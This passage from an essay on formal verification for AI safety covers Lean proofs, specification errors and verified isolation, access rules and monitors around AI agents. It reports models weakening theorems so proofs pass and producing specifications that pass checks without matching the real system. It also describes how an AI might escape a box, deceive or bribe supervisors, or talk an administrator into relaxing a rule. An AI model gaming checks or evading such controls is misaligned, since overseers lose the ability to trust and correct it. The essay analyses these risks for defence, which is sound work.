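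The mathematics is sound, but the result applies only to a translator that must, for every possible text, either translate it faithfully or correctly report that it can't. It doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know", or to one that adds "if such an n exists" to the theorem. The result also doesn't show how often real documents contain such definitions. The halting problem sets a similar limit on verification in general, but people still verified seL4.

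More usefully, they warn that Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A careless translation would therefore set n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean would accept a theorem about a number that the textbook failed to define.

Translating a whole text faithfully is also hard in practice. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. For one book it reported success on 56% of the target statements, but a Lean user who examined them could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

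Even a faithful translation may not capture what people wanted. The official Navier–Stokes problem, which the mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000, allows an external force to act on the fluid. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's solution depends on a highly contrived force, while most experts were interested in what happens without one. Three mathematicians soon proved that the method can't work without such a force. An expert wrote this specification and the whole field could read it for 26 years, yet it had a world gap. The gap isn't purely a problem with AI, because two mathematicians had been developing the same approach for years.

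### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and within a day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib had certified it as correct. They could do so quickly because the statement is short. If ζ is the Riemann zeta function, it says that

for every complex number s: if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, ..., then the real part of s is 1/2.

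This statement and the definition of ζ were already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the statement more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof passed Buzzard's four tests. Experts in number theory had vetted the statement, and dozens of people compiled the code. Volunteers put the official statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, including con-leche and con-ron, then accepted an exported copy of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

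*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records many of these checks. All 175,187 parts compiled, and the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. The Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, which ruled out a tampered definition. The Nanoda checker finished in about 28 minutes. With these checks, people could know that the theorem was true without reading the 17 million lines.

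### Why software is harder

The chance that a checked theorem misleads its readers is at most

P(the checkers are wrong) + P(the statement does not mean what readers think).

For the Riemann hypothesis, both terms are tiny. For a program, the first can be just as small, but the second is often much larger. The Signal proofs, for example, rest on tens of thousands of lines of specifications and definitions. Much of a specification like that may be new, and it will usually have far fewer readers than a famous conjecture.

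Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. Their example is a queue that several parts of a program share. Before proving anything, someone has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, which operations must run without interruption, and what happens if memory runs out. De Moura also discusses the shift towards specifications in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*

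The shift matters more if one model writes the specification, the program and the proof. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a model rewarded for finishing the proof has an incentive to weaken the theorem. In one study they cite, researchers gave a model a deliberately false step, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The model wrote it in Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so anything follows from that assumption, including the false conclusion.

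In another case, researchers asked Claude to model how etcd, a widely used database, keeps its servers in agreement. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the protocol, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's code. Nearly all the specifications from the leading models in that study were grammatically correct, but they scored only about 46% for agreement with the real systems.

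### How well do models and people write specifications?

Models do much better on small programs. In 2025, the best model completed one of the 161 tasks in the CLEVER benchmark. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that newer AI agents completed up to 59 under the original rules.

The hidden specifications, which people had written, were a large part of the problem. They tended to be too weak. With the agents' help, Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. In 13 further cases, the English description had more than one reasonable reading, so an agent could write a good specification and still fail.

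The best agent wrote a valid specification for 98.8% of the tasks, but the agents themselves judged validity, and the researchers inspected the results. Tolmach and Klaus cite another study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications, so the true figure may well be lower. The tasks were also short exercises with examples, much simpler than a database.

The audit suggests that careful people are not reliable reviewers of specifications either. CLEVER is a public benchmark about specifications, yet half of its own human-written specifications were faulty. An earlier automatic testing method had flagged only 18. Letting AI search for errors therefore seems sensible even when people wrote the specification. But when the English has two reasonable readings, only the person who wanted the program can say which was intended.

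Some checks don't depend on careful reading. A team can require an example that satisfies a theorem's assumptions, which would have exposed the impossible assumption 3ˣ = 5. It can write down the theorem before the model starts the proof and afterwards compare it with what was proved, as the volunteers did for the Riemann hypothesis. It can also disable parts of the program to see whether the proof still succeeds, the method that exposed IronFleet's missing requirement. If the specification includes a model of existing code, the team can test that model against the code, as Amazon's engineers did. Tolmach and Klaus also recommend this testing. They would rather translate the code with a fixed set of rules than with a language model, because correcting one faulty rule corrects every translation that used it.

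## How much safety comes from verifying the software and hardware around a model?

Most requirements for the software around a model concern other software, such as which program may read which file. These are much easier to specify than requirements about people or the physical world, and engineers have verified many systems of this kind.

Quinn Dougherty therefore proposes hardening the systems around the model instead of the model itself. Dougherty would not try to write human values as a specification, because a powerful optimiser would exploit every mistake in it. A more useful target is SSH, the software that administrators use to log in to remote servers. A proof can show that an SSH server's code matches its specification, but attackers can still look for mistakes in the specification or for physical effects that the proof ignores. Dougherty compares proofs to slices of Swiss cheese,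 because each has holes and defenders need several.

Dougherty would also box AI systems so that they could affect the world only by submitting a program, along with a proof that the program meets a specification written by people. This would work best for programs that turn an input into an output without affecting anything else, since specifications for other programs are much harder to write. Dougherty concedes that a sufficiently superhuman AI could probably still escape, but is betting that AI will become extremely good at proofs before it becomes that dangerous. The proofs of 2026 suggest that Dougherty was right at least about AI's skill at proofs.

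### Omohundro's provable hardware

According to Dougherty, Steve Omohundro would rather close the world gap than rely on layers with holes in them. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks a formal rule before it allows an action. Examples include their chips that run only proved programs and an aircraft that will not fly into buildings. Higher-level contracts would govern changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then cover the processors that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

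In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro argues that human supervisors are not enough because they think too slowly to control AGI, and because an AI could bribe, blackmail or deceive them. He wants people to write the rules in advance and machines to enforce them. In *Provably Safe AI*, Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro expect AI to replace insecure software fairly quickly, but they describe replacing insecure hardware as a much larger project.

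The plan depends on controlling nearly all powerful hardware. Omohundro accepts that an AI hiding on uncontrolled machines could be a huge problem, and expects the transition to be the most dangerous period. The politics are difficult too. Ammann now directs the British programme and writes in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. Dougherty's approach is easier to start, because a verified SSH server protects the organisation that installs it even if no one else installs one.

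### Software that serves models

A server that handled one request at a time would be simple but very slow. Donaldson names three of the optimisations that Keystone has to cover. Continuous batching processes many users' texts together and adds new ones as others finish. Prefix caching saves intermediate results and reuses them for other texts with the same beginning. Paged attention stores those results in small blocks scattered across the processor's memory. A mistake in any of these could mix up two users' data.

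If w again stands for the weights and n users send the texts c₁, ..., cₙ at the same time, Keystone's goal of matching the transformer's definition becomes

for every i from 1 to n: reply to cᵢ = transformer(w, cᵢ).

If the model picks words at random, the random numbers are another input. The right-hand side contains no other user's text, so a proof of this equation would also show that no user's reply depends on what another user typed.

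Rounding complicates this, as it does for proofs about networks. *VeriLLM* (2025), which proposes a way to check models running on other people's computers, describes exact checking as infeasible partly for this reason. The Keystone team could fix the order of additions, or prove only that the model's scores for each possible next word are within a small margin of the exact scores. But a proof that allows small differences doesn't rule out all influence from other users' texts, because the number of texts in a batch can affect the rounding and occasionally change a word in the reply. The effect would be tiny, but the team would need a separate proof of isolation.

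Prefix caching can also leak information through response times. If users share a cache and a reply starts unusually quickly, the server has probably just processed a text with the same beginning. An attacker who guesses the opening of a confidential document could find out whether somebody else has submitted it. Every reply would still satisfy the equation, so preventing the leak would require a timing clause in the specification or a separate cache for each customer.

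Customers would also need evidence that the company is running the verified program. The company could attach a cryptographic proof to each answer, but *VeriLLM* puts the overhead of such proofs at several orders of magnitude.

### Isolation and cryptography

seL4 already isolates programs from one another, and its partitions held in the HACMS trials. But AI servers use many processor cores, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that the multi-core version of seL4 was still unverified. It blames a lack of methods for reasoning about programs that run at the same time. The xv6 proof, which covers eight cores, suggests that this obstacle is no longer fundamental.

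Cloud companies mostly use larger programs for isolation. The same essay estimates the work of verifying them by assuming that effort grows with the square of the amount of code:

effort = 20 person-years × (lines of code / 10,000)² / speed-up from AI.

Firecracker, which runs separate virtual machines for Amazon's customers, has about 50,000 lines of code. If AI makes verification 27 times as fast, roughly the improvement from seL4 to xv6, verifying Firecracker would take about 19 person-years. But Firecracker relies on KVM, a part of Linux with about 150,000 lines, which would take another 167 person-years. Both estimates are rough because they assume that effort grows with the square of the number of lines, a rule based on very few projects. Code that divides into independent pieces should take less work.

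Cryptography is the easiest target, as the HACL* library has already shown. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals on cybersecurity, suggests building on such libraries to verify whole SSH and web-encryption servers. For an SSH server, the proof would show that no sequence of bytes from a stranger can make it misuse memory or open a session without a valid login. This would be valuable because a single bug in such a server, like regreSSHion in 2024, can give attackers complete control of a machine. The proof would assume that the cryptographic algorithms are hard to break, which nobody has proved.

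### Access rules for agents

An AI agent needs permission to use files, programs and websites. ARIA suggests controlling this with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each allow a particular kind of access. An agent without the token for a file cannot open that file. If the agent starts a helper, it can pass on only permissions that it already has:

permissions(helper) ⊆ permissions(agent).

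The call assumes an attacker has already taken over the agent, for instance by prompt injection. The proof doesn't depend on the model behaving well, so it remains valid when developers replace the model. seL4 manages permissions in a similar way, and Amazon's authorization engine already applies verified rules to requests in its cloud. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now funds eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents.

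This kind of rule can limit damage even when it can't prevent it. Suppose a company lets an agent pay any of 40 approved suppliers up to $10,000 a day each. Verified payment software can guarantee that the agent pays nobody else. An attacker with an accomplice at one supplier could still make the agent pay false invoices, but the company could lose at most 40 × $10,000 = $400,000 a day. Limiting total payments to $20,000 a day would reduce the maximum loss to that amount. Both limits work even if nobody can recognise a false invoice.

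ARIA also suggests proving that every output, including requests to use tools, goes through a fixed series of checks before it leaves the system. ARIA's call describes this guarantee as structural, not semantic. If one of the checks is a learned filter that misses 5% of dangerous answers, the proof shows that no output can bypass the filter, but it doesn't lower the filter's miss rate.

Like the proposals to make agents prove that their planned actions are safe, *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI attach a machine-checkable proof of compliance to each answer. Amazon has introduced automated reasoning checks for agents, as discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*.

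### A speed limiter for a learned controller

A moving vehicle can't refuse an action and wait, as payment software can, because it has to do something at every moment. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for such machines. A complex, unverified controller drives the vehicle, and a simple, verified controller stands by as a backup. A verified switch gives the backup control whenever waiting longer to switch could be unsafe.

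Suppose a neural network drives a delivery vehicle towards a stop line. The vehicle is d metres from the line and moving at v metres per second. It can speed up by at most A = 2 metres per second each second, and its brakes can slow it by at least b = 5. The switch measures d and v every T = 0.1 seconds. It leaves the network in control only if

v·T + A·T²/2 + (v + A·T)²/(2b) ≤ d.

The first two terms give the distance the vehicle would travel before the next measurement if the network accelerated as hard as possible. The last term is the distance it would then need to stop. If the condition fails, the backup applies the brakes fully.

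At 13 metres per second and 20 metres from the line, the left side is about 18.7, so the network stays in control. At 14 metres per second it is about 21.6, so the backup takes over and brakes. The vehicle then stops after 14²/(2 × 5) = 19.6 metres, 40 centimetres before the line. The switch therefore works as a speed limiter. Its limit is about 13.4 metres per second at 20 metres and falls as the vehicle gets closer.

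The proof that the vehicle never crosses the line is an induction, like the proof about sorting. The invariant is

v²/(2b) ≤ d,

which means that the vehicle can still stop in time. If the network is in control, the switch's condition ensures that the invariant will still hold at the next measurement. If the backup is braking, the distance needed to stop shrinks at least as fast as the distance left. Nothing in this argument mentions the network's weights, so it holds for every network, including a badly trained or malicious one. It does not show that the vehicle will ever arrive, because a network that never moves also satisfies it.

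The guarantee depends on the brakes working as well as assumed. On a wet road, they might slow the vehicle by only 3 metres per second each second. From 14 metres per second, it would need nearly 33 metres to stop and would overrun the line by about 13 metres. Engineers could always assume wet-road braking, but the vehicle would then drive more slowly on dry roads. Ammann still recommends the run-time monitors from the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal. One of these could detect weak braking, but only once the vehicle had started to brake.

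The switch also needs the value of d. A map can supply the position of a stop line, but a learned component has to detect pedestrians, and the proof doesn't guarantee safety if that component misses one. The backup must also be safe in every situation where it might take over. Stopping a car on a railway crossing isn't safe, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. Sha's example of a suitable backup was the Boeing 777's secondary flight controller, which used the simpler, well-tested control laws of the older 747.

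A chatbot's obvious backup is to refuse to answer. But nobody can write the condition for switching to it, because that would require defining a harmful answer.

### How the targets score

Here is how these targets compare on the four conditions.

| Target | Small trusted core | Crisp specification | Stable interface | High cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that serves models | Partly: the definition is short, but the optimised server is much longer | Yes, apart from rounding and timing | Partly: model designs and chips change often | Yes: leaks and outages |
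| Isolation | Yes for seL4, less so for cloud software | Yes: no unauthorised reading or writing | Mostly | Yes: one customer could read another's data |
| Access rules for agents | Yes: the software that checks permissions | Yes for the mechanism, but each company has to choose good rules | Partly: companies keep adding tools | Yes, and rising as agents do more |
| Cryptography | Yes | Yes: published definitions | Yes | Yes: stolen data and passwords |
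| Simple monitors | Yes: a short calculation | Yes, if sensors can measure what matters | Mostly: a new vehicle needs new numbers | Yes: injuries |
| Chips that run only proved programs | No: the chip, its factory and its supply chain all matter | Yes for checking proofs, no for defining "safe" | Unknown: nobody has built one | Yes |

Cryptography and simple monitors most resemble formal verification's past successes. Omohundro's chips resemble them least, mostly because the plan needs many parts to work at once.

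### What the proofs leave open

A proof that the system obeys its rules excludes every action the rules forbid, but it doesn't exclude harmful actions that the rules leave out. Even a fully verified server can correctly compute a harmful answer, and a verified access rule permits any harmful action it wasn't written to forbid.

It is hard to extend F to cover everything in H. A critic of Omohundro's proposals pointed out that we can prove a program resists attacks on itself, because we have all its code, but it is much harder to prove that the program never harms anything else. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, and ruling that out would require a model of every system the program can reach.

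Attackers can also use routes that the proofs don't model, including physical ones. For example, repeatedly reading certain memory locations can flip bits in nearby ones, and Omohundro notes that this affects some Nvidia graphics processors. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents doesn't rule out such an attack, although engineers could also prove that their software avoids the dangerous access patterns.

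An AI that can't break an access rule might instead persuade an administrator to relax it, and the verified software would then correctly enforce the new rule. Provable contracts would make rules harder to change, but they would also delay people trying to correct a bad rule.

Unverified parts of a system can also undermine a verified one. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems were in the code that connected the verified part to the network and disk. ARIA wants to extend proofs from source code down to compiled programs and eventually to the chip, because attackers can exploit any layer left unverified.

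Finally, a verified component protects only those who install it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives several reasons why people don't. Programs that use the popular OpenSSL would need rewriting to switch to miTLS, a verified web-encryption library that took about ten years to develop. CompCert can produce slower programs than ordinary compilers because it lacks some of their more aggressive optimisations, which nobody has verified. Firefox adopted HACL*, but first had to deal with machine-generated code that did not match its own style. AI can help with all these problems, but the operators of power grids and water plants are reluctant to install even urgent security updates.

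### Do partial barriers help?

Supporters of this approach accept most of these limits. In its call, ARIA says that proofs cannot prevent deception, misconfiguration, compromised suppliers or physical side channels. It argues that removing software bugs still makes attacks harder and lets defenders concentrate on the remaining threats. ARIA estimates that attacks using only software account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. Even perfect verification would therefore leave more than half of the losses, and some attackers would switch to other methods.

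How much the cost rises depends on the alternatives. An attacker who can choose a route will usually take the cheapest:

cost of attack = min(cost through software, cost through people, cost through hardware).

Suppose an attack through the software costs $50,000 and attacks by two other routes cost $200,000 and $1 million. If proofs make the software route practically impossible, the cost of the cheapest attack rises from $50,000 to $200,000. But if deceiving an employee costs only $10,000, that is the cheapest attack with or without the proofs.

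The same reasoning applies to an AI that tries to escape or seize control. Dougherty argues that an escaped model would find it harder to take over if power grids and other infrastructure were much more secure than the threat from ordinary criminals would justify. That would at least slow the model down and give people time to respond. An AI company also has more control than most organisations over the easier ways around isolation, since it decides whether a model can hold passwords, reach the internet or talk to the people who set its permissions. Verified isolation is most useful to a company that has already closed those easier routes.
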